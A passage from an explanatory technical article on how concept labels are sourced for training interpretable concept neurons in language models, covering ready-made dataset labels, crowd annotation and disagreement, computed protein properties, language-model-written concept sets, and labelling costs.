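# Sourcing concept labels for training interpretable neurons in generative language models

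## What a concept label is and how it trains a neuron

Language models are neural networks that predict text. The intermediate numbers they compute usually have no assigned meaning, which makes the models hard to inspect and correct. Some researchers therefore train models in which chosen units each represent a named property of text, such as the topic "sport" or the opinion "overpriced". Such a property is called a *concept*, and a unit trained to activate when its concept is present is called a *concept neuron*.

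A *concept label* records whether, or how strongly, a text has a concept. Every example used to train a concept neuron needs one. Labels can come from human annotators, automatic measurements, other language models, or similarity scores computed from the texts. The kinds of errors differ between these sources, and a neuron trained on wrong labels will respond to something other than the concept it is named after.

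### From token prediction to concept neurons

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It first computes a *hidden state* at each position, a vector, often thousands of numbers long, that summarises the token there and its context. A final linear layer turns the hidden state into one score per vocabulary token, called a logit. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) write the logit of token $y$ as $h^\top W_y$, where $h$ is the hidden state and $W_y$ is a vector of weights for that token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

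A *neuron* is a unit that outputs one number in such a vector. Ordinary training does not assign named concepts to neurons, but a *concept bottleneck layer* has one neuron for each named concept. The layer sits between the body of the network and the output, and an extra training term pulls each neuron towards its labels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes this method for image classifiers, which graded knee x-rays using concepts such as "bone spurs" and identified birds using attributes such as wing colour. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) applies the layer to models that generate images.

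### Three decisions inside "labelling"

The word "labelling" refers to three decisions: which concepts to use, which texts have them, and how much text one label covers. AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories (world, sport, business and technology), shows how these decisions can be made separately. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) used it to train a classifier and a text generator, both of which they call CB-LLMs.

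For the classifier, ChatGPT wrote the *concept set*, a fixed list of 216 concepts, using one query per category. A different and much cheaper model then decided which articles had which concepts by measuring how similar each article was to each concept's name. For the generator, Sun and colleagues skipped both steps and used the dataset's four categories as the concept set and its category labels as the concept labels.

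Concept labels can be assigned to each example separately or to a whole group at once. Radiologists assessed the concepts in each of Koh and colleagues' knee x-rays. The bird attributes were noisy, so Koh and colleagues assigned them by species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings", including any crow whose wings looked brown in its photograph.

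How much text one label covers is easy to overlook because the dataset usually fixes it without comment. An AG News article has one label for its whole length, but the concept neuron outputs a value at every token. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a neuron trained on restaurant reviews stays neutral at the word "zero" and turns strongly positive at "zero complaints", although those two words had no label of their own. Labels can also cover less than a document. Madsen and colleagues label short chunks of text for Steerling-8B, a language model with its own additive concept module.

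Mistakes in the three decisions have different effects. If the concept set omits a concept, the model has no neuron for it. If the labels mark the wrong texts, the neuron responds to the wrong thing. If the labeled span is too long, such as a whole article, the label is false of many sentences in it even though it is true of the article as a whole.

### Inside the generative CB-LLM

Sun and colleagues start from Llama3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. This *backbone* converts the tokens so far into a hidden state, which two parallel layers each take as input.

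One is the concept bottleneck layer, with four neurons for AG News. Its outputs pass through a ReLU, a function that replaces every negative number with zero. Sun and colleagues use it because a negative activation is ambiguous: a value of −3 on the sport neuron could mean that sport is absent or that the text is somehow the opposite of sport. The other layer is the *unsupervised channel*, a set of units with no assigned concepts. A final linear layer receives both sets of outputs and computes a logit for every token $v$ in the vocabulary. Leaving out a constant,

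$$\ell_v = \sum_{j=1}^{4} W_{vj}\,a_j + \sum_{m=1}^{u} U_{vm}\,r_m ,$$

where $a_j$ is the activation of concept neuron $j$, $r_m$ is the output of unsupervised unit $m$, and $W$ and $U$ hold the weights. The sum makes the sport neuron's contribution to the word "striker" easy to read off: it is the neuron's activation times one weight.

Without the unsupervised channel, the generator would barely work. Its final layer would have only four numbers for choosing among the entire vocabulary, so any two positions with the same four activations would get identical predictions, even if one needed a verb and the other a surname. A classifier needs only concepts that distinguish its categories. Sun and colleagues' AG News classifier, which sorts articles into four categories and passes everything through its 216 concept neurons, reaches 94.5% accuracy with corrected labels, against 95.1% for an ordinary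 fine-tuned model. Ismail and colleagues make the same point about images, noting that work on classification commonly assumes a nearly complete concept set, but that no one can list every property needed to draw a face.

The difference is one of degree, because a classifier's concept set can also be incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of an animal classifier with no concept for scales, which will struggle to recognise reptiles. Designers sometimes add unsupervised units to compensate for missing concepts.

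Training the generator involves several losses, quantities that the training procedure tries to make small. The *concept loss* compares the four concept activations with the article's label. It is a cross-entropy: softmax turns the activations into probabilities, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that falls on the labelled concept $c$,

$$\mathcal{L}_c = -\log \frac{e^{a_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4} e^{a_j}} ,$$

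averaged over all articles. Suppose that an article produces activations of 0 for world, 3 for sport, 1 for business and 0 for technology. Softmax gives sport a probability of about 0.81. If the label is "sport", the loss is 0.21 and training changes little. If the label is "business", the loss is 2.21, and training pushes the business neuron up and the sport neuron down for articles like this one.

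The four probabilities must add up to one, so this loss also treats the concepts as mutually exclusive. An article about a football club's share sale has to count as either sport or business. Ismail and colleagues avoid this by giving each concept its own yes-or-no loss, which suits concepts that overlap.

The *token loss* is the ordinary loss of a language model. For a text of $N$ tokens it is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}) ,$$

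again averaged over texts. It trains the concept neurons and the unsupervised channel together to predict the next word.

These two losses don't ensure that the concept neurons influence the text. The unsupervised channel can encode the article's topic along with everything else, and the final layer can then take the topic from that channel and give the concept neurons almost no weight. The sport neuron would still activate for sport articles, but changing its value would barely change the text.

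Sun and colleagues use adversarial training to remove concept information from the unsupervised channel. During training, a small linear classifier predicts the article's concept from the channel's output. A *detection loss*, $\mathcal{L}_d$, trains the classifier to predict correctly. A *negative entropy loss*, $\mathcal{L}_e = \sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the probability that the classifier gives to concept $k$, trains the unsupervised channel and the backbone to make these probabilities as even as possible. With four concepts, $\mathcal{L}_e$ is 0 when the classifier is certain and falls to its minimum of about −1.39 when every concept gets a probability of one quarter. As training proceeds, the unsupervised channel carries less topic information, and the final layer has to get it from the concept neurons. Sun and colleagues discard the classifier after training. The full objective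 is the sum of the four losses described so far and a fifth term, which penalises large weights between concept neurons and tokens and drives many of them to zero, so that each neuron affects fewer words.

A linear classifier can detect only information that shows up in a weighted sum of the channel's outputs, so topic information encoded nonlinearly may remain. Ismail and colleagues' alternative, an *orthogonality loss*, has a similar limitation. It pushes the vector for unknown concepts toward a right angle with the vector for each known concept, but two vectors at right angles can still carry the same information.

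### A neuron follows its labels

The concept loss receives each label as an index from one to four, and "sport" is a name that people attach to one of those indices. If someone swapped the names of the sport and business neurons but kept the labels the same, training would produce exactly the same weights. The name affects training only if someone uses it to produce the labels, for instance by asking another model which articles fit it.

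Suppose an annotator labels every article about a stadium, and no other article, as "sport". Reports of concerts, planning disputes and evacuations at stadiums get the label, while reports of chess and ocean sailing do not. Training will move the neuron towards responding to stadiums, because that gives the lowest loss. A user who later turns up the "sport" neuron should expect the model to write about stadiums.

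Correct labels can lead to the same result. If every sport article in the training data mentions a stadium and no other article does, a stadium detector and a sport detector have equal loss, so the labels don't determine which one the neuron learns. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) gives a similar example with images. In a dataset with cherries and no strawberries, the labels "Red Fruit" and "Circular Fruit" always agree, so a predictor of "Circular Fruit" can ignore shape and rely on color. The paper proves that such predictors exist with low error whenever a concept correlates strongly enough with others.

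Something like this seems to happen in trained image classifiers. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) tested models trained on bird photographs using saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of an image affects an output. The map for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird, and the map for "leg color" did not single out the leg. This may be because every bird of a species shared the same labels, so anything that identifies the species also predicts the colour of its legs. The evidence is limited because saliency maps are unreliable, and Margeloiu and colleagues concede that existing methods may be poorly suited to this kind of model.

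Testing the neuron on new examples may not expose the problem. Koh and colleagues note that a model can learn a spurious correlation and still have high concept accuracy if the test data are skewed in the same way as the training data. The sport neuron needs to be tested on articles about chess, or about concerts at Wembley, with labels that someone has checked.

### Detection, steerability and leakage

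*Detection* is how accurately a concept neuron recognises its concept in a text. Sun and colleagues count an AG News article as correctly classified when the most active of the four neurons is the one for the article's category. Their generator classifies 94.4% of articles correctly, compared with 94.9% for a Llama3-8B model fine-tuned only to classify. Correctness is judged against the dataset's labels, so a neuron trained to detect stadiums would score just as well if it were tested against stadium labels.

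*Steerability* is how reliably setting a concept neuron, or adding its direction to the hidden state, makes the concept appear in the generated text. Sun and colleagues start from an empty prompt, hold the target neuron at 100 and the others at 0, and generate 100 tokens. A separate classifier then categorizes each text, and the steerability score is the share of texts that land in the target category. This score drops sharply without the adversarial training. Even if the intervention had no effect, the score on AG News would still be about 25%, averaged over the four target categories. For images, Ismail and colleagues avoid counting samples that would have matched anyway. They keep only samples in which a classifier finds the concept absent, switch the concept on, and count how often it appears.

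Good detection does not guarantee good steering. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) extended the CB-LLM design to control four attributes of a review at once, such as its sentiment and the type of cuisine, using a short vector instead of a single neuron for each attribute. They searched for vectors that the model's own concept classifiers would label with the desired attributes. The search found such vectors, but the generated text matched the request only about as often as chance. These vectors lay three to seven times farther from those seen in training than vectors that steered the text successfully, so the generator had never learned to use inputs like them.

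*Leakage* occurs when a concept neuron carries information beyond the concept it is named for. In a medical example from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025), a model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which no concept covers. Training can then encode signs of spread in the activation for tumour grade, so a doctor who corrects the grade will change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the grade.

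Parisini and colleagues define leakage with mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $C_i$ be the true label of concept $i$, $\hat{C}_i$ the neuron's activation and $Y$ the output the model has to predict. Information about the task has leaked into the neuron if the activation shares more information with the output than the true label does, or $I(\hat{C}_i;Y) > I(C_i;Y)$. Information about another concept $j$ has leaked in if $I(\hat{C}_i;C_j) > I(C_i;C_j)$.

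Margeloiu and colleagues showed the task version in an x-ray experiment. They trained classifiers with a single concept neuron each and compared them with a predictor given that concept's true value. The predictor's error on arthritis severity ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. When the concept neuron and the rest of the network were trained together, the classifiers' error was only 0.44 to 0.50. The classifiers could not have done so much better than the predictor if their concept neurons had carried only the concept.

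The concept loss permits this. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the loss requires the concept to be recoverable from its unit but doesn't limit what else the unit encodes. The unit could even encode the whole input and still satisfy the loss. They add a penalty for any part of the unit's value that the label alone cannot predict.

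The generative CB-LLM has no such penalty. Its adversarial classifier keeps concept information out of the unsupervised channel, but nothing equivalent keeps other information out of the concept neurons. Carrying such information can even lower the token loss. For example, a sport neuron that activates at 4 for football and at 7 for tennis satisfies the label "sport" in both cases, and the difference helps the model predict the next word.

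Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should not try to remove all leakage, because a classifier with an incomplete concept set may need some of it to be accurate, and can still respond properly to a user's concept corrections if it was trained with such corrections. This defence is fair for a classifier that has nowhere else to put the missing information, but weaker for a generator's concept neurons, because the generator has an unsupervised channel for whatever the labels leave out.

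## Labels supplied by people and by measurement

Labels that already exist take the least work to obtain. Every text in a classification dataset has a category, and Sun and colleagues used the categories of three more datasets as they had those of AG News. SST2 (film review sentences) and Yelp Polarity (business reviews) each supply two concepts, positive and negative. DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, supplies 14 types of thing, such as company, athlete, village and album.

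Because every text has a known right answer, Sun and colleagues could score detection by counting correct answers. Accuracy on these three datasets ranged from 96.4% (SST2) to 99.2% (DBpedia), again close to an ordinary fine-tuned model. They could not score their classifiers' neurons this way. The Yelp classifier, for example, has 248 concepts written by ChatGPT, and no dataset records which reviews contain the concept "overpriced". Instead, crowd workers rated how well the texts that most strongly activated a neuron fitted its name. These ratings can reveal that a neuron activates on the wrong texts, but not how many relevant texts it missed.

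Using class labels limits a generator to a small set of concepts. The Yelp generator has two concept neurons, compared with 248 in the classifier, and the DBpedia generator has 14, compared with 476. A user can ask the Yelp generator for a negative review but not for one that complains about prices. The datasets' creators wanted to test classifiers and had no reason to choose categories useful for controlling a text generator. A "negative" label also covers complaints about the food, the bill and the waiter, so the neuron can't learn to separate them from the labels alone.

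### The toxicity chatbot

Sun and colleagues also used ready-made labels to build a chatbot from Llama3-8B with four concept neurons. One neuron should activate when the user's query is benign, and another when it is harmful. The other two control the reply. Turning up one produces a benign answer, and turning up the other produces a toxic one. Because detection and control are separate, a user can force a benign reply to a query that the chatbot has flagged as harmful. On the test set, accuracy at detecting toxicity was 0.9996 and the steerability score was 0.9137.

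The training data combined two datasets, ToxicDPOqa and ToxicChat. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes how people and software labelled 10,166 prompts that users had typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna. Four of the researchers first labelled a trial set of 720 prompts, and at least three had to agree on each final label. To save work on the rest, they ran an automatic toxicity scorer, Perspective API, and labelled 4,668 prompts with very low scores as non-toxic. On the trial set, this method would have missed one toxic prompt in 48. Two annotators labelled each remaining prompt and discussed any disagreement until they resolved it. The researchers then used GPT-4 to help find toxic prompts that the annotators had missed.

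The chatbot's detection accuracy of 0.9996 looks too high. About 7% of the ToxicChat prompts are toxic. If the chatbot's test set had the same mix, that accuracy would mean missing fewer than one toxic prompt in a hundred. When Lin and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, on ToxicChat alone, it missed 31 in a hundred, and about a quarter of the prompts it flagged were not toxic. Llama3-8B is a stronger model, but that may not explain the whole gap. The two datasets may also differ in style. If most of the harmful queries came from ToxicDPOqa and most of the benign ones from ToxicChat, a neuron could score well by detecting which dataset a query came from, just as a stadium detector can pass for a sport detector. Testing on harmful and benign queries from a third source would help settle the question.

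### Asking people about chosen concepts

Researchers can pay people to label concepts that no existing dataset provides. The best-known example for text is *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022), a set of restaurant reviews built to compare methods of explaining what classifiers do, though researchers soon used it to train concept neurons. Each review is labeled positive, negative or unknown on four aspects of the meal: food, service, ambiance and noise. "Unknown" means that the review expresses no opinion on that aspect.

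Abraham and colleagues asked crowd workers to rewrite 2,299 real reviews, changing one aspect at a time and keeping everything else the same. In their toy example, a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter. One worker might say the lobster was terrible, and another might remove any mention of it. The rewriting produced 15,089 texts in all. Five workers then labelled each text for its aspects, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars.

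The rewrites address a problem that adding ordinary labels would not. In ordinary reviews, good food and good service tend to go together, so a "food" neuron can match its labels fairly well by responding to general enthusiasm. That shortcut fails on a pair of reviews that differ only in the food. Abraham and colleagues trained RoBERTa to predict the aspects and got an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.90 with all 11,728 training texts, against 0.88 when they kept only one text from each family of rewrites. That gain is small, and some of it may come from having more text. However, it might be larger on test reviews that include more cases where the shortcut fails.

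For 99% of the rewrites, at least three of the five workers chose the aspect label that the rewriter had aimed for. Workers agreed less on the star ratings, and only 88% of texts had a majority rating. The 99% figure makes the labels look slightly more reliable than they are, because a rewriter who sets out to make the food sound terrible will usually make it obvious.

Tan, Bo and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, used these aspects to train concept neurons in text classifiers based on small language models such as BERT and GPT-2. They also wanted film concepts, which they had to label themselves. Two master's students labelled 200 IMDB reviews for acting, storyline, emotional arousal and cinematography, and a third annotator settled their disagreements. The students' agreement was 85.7% by a strict matching measure. Only 100 of the reviews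 were for training, so Tan and colleagues added further concepts and labels from ChatGPT.

Their counts also show why high accuracy on a human-labelled concept can mean little. The noise label is "unknown" in 78.7% of the 5,113 restaurant reviews they counted, so a neuron that always predicted "unknown" would be right that often. ChatGPT, which Tan and colleagues tested against the human labels, was right 77.7% of the time.

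Crowd labels like these are still used. *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026), for example, takes the majority vote on each of CEBaB's four aspects as the concept label. Crowd-labelled datasets have stayed small because of the cost. Abraham and colleagues paid each worker $0.35 to label ten examples, or 17.5 cents for five opinions on one example. At that rate, collecting five opinions on each of Yelp Polarity's 560,000 training reviews would cost about $98,000, and every new concept would require more labelling by the workers.

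### Properties that a program can compute

Some concepts can be labeled without relying on anyone's opinion. In *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design*, Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) trained CB-pLM on proteins, which are chains of amino acids. The model treats each amino acid as a token and learns to fill in masked ones. Of its 718 concepts, 14 are physical or chemical properties that a program, Biopython, computes from the sequence. Aromaticity, for instance, is the share of amino acids in the chain that are phenylalanine, tryptophan or tyrosine. The other 704 are annotations from a protein database, such as the organism a protein comes from, its function, or the part of the cell where it works.

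Most proteins lack values for most concepts. A missing annotation doesn't mean that the protein lacks the property, because it may be that nobody has checked. Ismail and colleagues therefore fill each gap with a default value and remove its error from the loss. If $m_i$ is 1 when concept $i$ has a recorded value and 0 when it doesn't, the concept loss for one protein is in effect

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} m_i\,(c_i-\hat{c}_i)^2 ,$$

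where $k$ is the number of concepts, $c_i$ is the recorded value and $\hat{c}_i$ is the model's prediction. A gap contributes nothing, so it cannot teach a neuron that the concept is absent.

Computed labels also make control easy to check. After CB-pLM changes a protein, Biopython can compute the property again, without a classifier or a human judge. For each of the 14 computed concepts, Ismail and colleagues tried to raise the value in the 10,000 proteins where it was lowest and reduce it in the 10,000 where it was highest. They masked 5% of each sequence, set the concept to its maximum or minimum, and had the model fill in the masked positions. The property moved in the intended direction almost every time. Other models of similar size, which receive the desired properties as extra input, did over 15% worse, and their average change was about a third as large. When the researchers targeted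 water repellence and electric charge together, CB-pLM moved both in the intended direction in 94% of cases, compared with about 25% expected by chance.

Part of that advantage comes from the choice of which amino acids to mask rather than from the concept neurons. CB-pLM masks the amino acids that most reduce the property, while one of the two rival models masks at random, and Ismail and colleagues found that choosing positions well doubles the effect of an intervention. The other rival also chooses its positions, so it is the fairer comparison, and CB-pLM outperformed it too. There is much less evidence for the 704 annotated concepts. Ismail and colleagues tested two of them, the species labels for rice and human, by setting each to ten times its maximum activation. A separate classifier then assigned most of the resulting proteins to the intended species.

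Exact labels did not guarantee that the model learned the exact definition. Tryptophan is the heaviest amino acid, yet its final-layer weight for the molecular weight concept is negative. Ismail and colleagues suspect a bias in the data, because tryptophan is rare and its frequency may vary with protein length. The scale of a label also matters. When they deliberately normalised the aromaticity values badly, the concept's output weights ended up near zero, and changing the concept had no effect on the protein.

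At least for image classifiers, pretrained models that link pictures to words could already supply concept labels without annotated data. Ismail and colleagues rejected this approach. They argue that such labels make concept predictions less reliable, and that no good general-purpose model exists for predicting the concepts of a protein. The second reason doesn't apply to English, since many language models can judge whether a review complains about prices. The first might, and experiments could test it. But measurement doesn't carry over well from proteins to English. A program can count the words in a review or find the price of a meal, but there is no formula for detecting sarcasm.

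### When annotators disagree

For aromaticity, "ground truth" has a plain meaning: anyone who runs the program gets the same number. For tone and offence, the nearest equivalent is what a group of people said, and they often disagree. *Just Say No* (2021) reports a study in which five crowd workers judged whether the comments in each of 2,000 conversations were offensive. Any two workers agreed 82.8% of the time. Much of that agreement is what chance would produce, because most comments fall into the same category. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

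$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e} ,$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was only 0.42, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 70%. The same caution applies to ToxicChat, whose annotators agreed on 96% of the trial prompts. Two people who each marked 7% of the prompts as toxic at random would agree on about 87%.

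Agreement also falls when the opinion is implied. In *EMBRACE* (2025), annotators of conversations between people and chatbots scored 0.83 on kappa, a similar chance-corrected measure, when judging the user's stance, but 0.57 when judging opinions the user only implied. For conversations between people, the figures were 0.55 and 0.40.

These votes have to be turned into a number for training, usually by majority vote. Abraham and colleagues also released every individual vote, so a neuron could be trained on the spread instead. Majority voting treats labels as equally certain even when the workers agreed on one and disagreed on another. For example, when one review described the food as "average", three workers read that as negative, one as positive, and one as no opinion, but all five marked "above average" in another review as positive.

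With $q_k$ as the share of workers who chose answer $k$ and $p_k$ as the model's probability for it, the loss for training on the spread is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k ,$$

which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the votes. Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 for the "average" food and splits the rest evenly. Under the majority label the loss is 0.11, and further training pushes the probability still closer to 1. Under the spread the loss is 1.26, compared with 0.95 for a prediction that matches the votes, so training makes the model less confident.

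With majority labels, what a neuron learns can also depend on how many people the researchers ask. If 60% of people find a kind of joke offensive, a random panel of five will have a majority for "offensive" only 68% of the time, so similar jokes will get opposite labels. A model trained on many such jokes would settle at a probability of 0.68 with majority labels and 0.60 with the full spread of answers. Larger panels would move the first figure towards 1 but would not change the second.

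The majority vote can be the better label because some split votes come from mistakes rather than real differences of opinion. One of the five workers may have misread the review or clicked the wrong button. A majority vote would usually remove that mistake, while the spread of votes preserves it. For "does this review mention noise?", most disagreement is probably error, so the majority seems the better label. Disagreement about tone and offence is often part of what the neuron should represent, which favours the spread. This reasoning is based on the form of the loss, and experiments on concept neurons would have to confirm it.

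The choice also affects testing. Abraham and colleagues put every review without a clear majority, along with all its rewrites, in the training set so that the right answers in the test set would not be in doubt. This makes scores easier to interpret, but a neuron's reported accuracy then leaves out the reviews that people found hardest to judge. Lin and colleagues had annotators talk until they agreed, which similarly leaves no spread of votes to learn from. Neither method of combining votes can correct for who was asked. ToxicChat's annotators were four researchers on the project, so a neuron trained on their labels learns what they considered toxic.

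## Concept sets and labels written by a language model

A language model can replace human annotators both in proposing concepts and in judging which ones apply to each text. A few replies from a chatbot can supply hundreds of concepts, but judging a large dataset against them can take hundreds of millions of decisions.

### One prompt per class

For each class, Sun and colleagues prompted ChatGPT with four concepts they had written and asked for more in the same form. For negative film reviews, they gave examples including "Flat or one-dimensional characters" and "Uninteresting cinematography" and asked for 100 more. They asked for 50 per class for AG News and 30 per class for DBpedia.

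The researchers' own examples evidently went into the concept sets too, since counting them gives exactly the sizes that Sun and colleagues report: 208 for film reviews (two classes with 104 concepts each), 216 for news (four with 54) and 476 for DBpedia (14 with 34). Yelp's two prompts would also give 208, but its set has 248 concepts, so ChatGPT may have listed more than it was asked for. The researchers' examples included "Overpriced", and ChatGPT added others such as "Unattractive store layout" and "Engaging podcasts".

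None of these prompts contained a text from the dataset, so ChatGPT could only list what such texts usually contain, and some of its concepts don't fit the data. One AG News article reports that China's mobile phone network had reached the last of its ethnic minority regions. The concept that contributed most to the classifier's prediction was "telecommunications and 5G technology", but many of the articles date from 2004, long before 5G existed. The neuron has probably learned something like "mobile phones". For a review of a Cirque du Soleil show, the top explanation was "Engaging podcasts". The labels for both neurons were similarity scores, which give every concept a number whether or not any text contains it. A judge answering yes or no would probably have found almost no examples of podcasts, which would have exposed the problem.

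Other concepts overlap. The top five explanations for one film review include both "Touching and heartfelt moments" and "Unforgettable and heartwarming moments", so a user who wanted the model to ignore sentimentality would have to find and switch off both neurons. ChatGPT's lists also describe typical texts, and a particular text may lack the listed features. For an encyclopedia entry about the classification and range of a genus of flowering plants, the top explanation was "The plant's historical or cultural symbolism", which the entry never mentions. Social stereotypes could enter a concept set in the same way, for example through a list of features "often present" in news about a particular country, but Sun and colleagues did not test for them.

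Language models have also written invalid concepts for image classifiers. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) lists examples from three published concept sets that language models wrote for identifying birds in photographs. They include "a trackpad or mouse", "a Mohs hardness of 10" and several descriptions of birdsong, all of which had passed the original researchers' filters. A classifier can use such concepts and still be highly accurate. Debole and colleagues suspect that a long enough list can help a classifier even when its concepts are meaningless, because each added concept's score can carry some information about the species.

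### Proposing concepts from the data

Showing the language model some of the texts makes it less likely to propose concepts that never occur in them. Atlas, a concept library for language models, builds its concept set from tagged text. In *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023) introduced an earlier approach, Text Bottleneck Models, which uses a classifier's mistakes. It starts with no concepts and tries to add one in each of 30 rounds.

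Suppose the model already has the concepts "Atmosphere" and "Food Quality". A three-star review that praises both but complains about a limited menu gets the same scores on both as a five-star review that praises everything. GPT-4 receives groups of texts like these that the model predicts poorly, along with their correct labels and the existing concepts, and proposes a new concept that would separate them, such as "Menu Variety". The new concept is kept only if it improves predictions on a random sample of the training texts by more than a set amount.

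Three of the paper's authors rated the resulting concepts on six datasets. Only 1% were irrelevant to the task, but 25% duplicated another concept and 15% restated the answer the classifier was meant to predict. (Ludan and colleagues call this last fault leakage, a different sense of the word from the one introduced earlier.) The test for keeping a concept encourages restatement, because the best predictor of a restaurant's star rating is a concept equivalent to that rating. When Ludan and colleagues trained five models on CEBaB's restaurant reviews, the two most accurate both had concepts of this kind, such as "Overall Restaurant Quality". In a text generator, a neuron for that concept would add little to a "positive review" neuron.

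The test can also accept concepts that are too specific. With only 50 training reviews, performance peaked at around five concepts and then fell as the models added ones like "Menu Misrepresentation".

Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, guard against this by testing proposals on data that did not inspire them. Their method, BC-LLM, keeps a small, fixed number of concepts and repeatedly tries to replace one. It randomly splits the data in half and gives the language model a summary of one half, made of the phrases that best predict the outcome once the remaining concepts have been taken into account. The language model proposes replacements and labels the texts for them. In the simplest version, with one candidate at a time, BC-LLM accepts the replacement with probability

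$$\alpha=\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(y_{\text{held}}\mid y_{\text{seen}},\mathbf{c}')}{p(y_{\text{held}}\mid y_{\text{seen}},\mathbf{c})}\right\},$$

where $\mathbf{c}$ is the current set of concepts, $\mathbf{c}'$ is the set with the replacement, and $y_{\text{seen}}$ and $y_{\text{held}}$ are the outcomes in the two halves. The probabilities also depend on the texts, which the formula leaves out. A candidate that makes the held-out outcomes more likely always gets in. One that makes them half as likely gets in half the time, which keeps the search from settling too early. The result is a collection of concept sets, and the share of them that contain a concept indicates how much confidence it deserves. In a model predicting which heart failure patients would return to hospital, "history of drug use" appeared in 76% of the sets.

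Feng and colleagues tested whether the search finds the right concepts by simulating an outcome for real clinical notes from five known concepts, including smoking and unemployment. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted the outcome as well as a model given the true concepts, and it recovered more of those concepts than rival methods did. On bird photographs, it distinguished species within the same family with 68.0% accuracy, compared with 55.5% for a model that used a fixed list of 370 concepts written by a language model. A model using human-chosen attributes scored 65.8%, which is too close to BC-LLM's score to establish a difference.

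Both methods build classifiers and need an outcome to predict. This makes them harder to use for a text generator, whose users may want to control properties that don't predict any class. Formality, for example, may not help predict whether a review is positive, so neither search would select for it. A version for generators would need another test, perhaps whether a concept helps predict the next token or whether users ask for it.

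### The cost of judging every pair

Once the concepts are chosen, a language model can label a text by answering a question about each concept. For every concept, Ludan and colleagues had GPT-4 write a question, a list of possible answers and a guide to choosing between them. GPT-4 then extracted relevant passages from each text, reasoned about them and chose an answer. A fixed rule converted the answer into a number. For "Build Quality" in product reviews, "positive" became +1, "negative" became −1, and "uncertain", "not applicable" and replies that the software could not read became 0. A neuron trained on these numbers would therefore have the same target for a review that never mentions build quality as for one that GPT-4 failed to label.

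Text Bottleneck Models feed GPT-4's answers straight into a linear layer instead of training concept neurons, so they must query GPT-4 again for every new text. A model with trained concept neurons needs the answers only for its training data, but labelling every pair of $m$ texts and $k$ concepts still takes $m \times k$ judgements. For DBpedia, that is 560,000 × 476 = 266,560,000.

Sun and colleagues timed this kind of labelling on 1,000 texts from each dataset, using Llama3-8B-Instruct as the judge. *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (Sun, Oikarinen and Weng, 2024), an earlier paper on the same classifiers, gives the sizes of the full training sets. The last column shows the time per text multiplied by the number of texts in the full training set.

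| Dataset | Training texts | Concepts | Judgements | Hours per 1,000 texts | Time for all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 6,920 | 208 | 1.4 million | 3.37 | 23 hours |
| AG News | 120,000 | 216 | 25.9 million | 4.26 | 21 days |
| Yelp Polarity | 560,000 | 248 | 138.9 million | 8.11 | 189 days |
| DBpedia | 560,000 | 476 | 266.6 million | 8.75 | 204 days |

The running time is manageable for a small dataset but prohibitive for a large one, at least on this setup. The DBpedia figure is equivalent to about 15 judgements a second, and twenty copies of the setup would finish in about ten days.

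Organising the questions better would also help. BC-LLM asks about up to ten candidate concepts in one query. With five concepts and five passes, it requires 25 rounds of queries, and ten candidates per round makes 250 judgements per text, about as many as for Yelp's 248 concepts. Feng and colleagues present this as much cheaper than judging a fixed list of hundreds or thousands of concepts, but for a list as long as Yelp's, the saving comes from asking about several concepts per query, which would work just as well with a fixed list. *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) keeps a separate yes-or-no question for each label but caches the text so that the model doesn't process it afresh for every question.

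Another option is to label only some of the texts and train a smaller model on them. Ludan and colleagues suggest this as a way to replace GPT-4, and a concept neuron could learn from a sample in the same way. This would work least well for rare concepts. A random sample of 1,000 DBpedia entries contains about 71 from each class, so a concept found only in a tenth of the plant entries would have about seven positive examples. Bhan, Choho and colleagues, in *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead use a small language model to build the labels for their text classifiers.

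### How well the labels match people's

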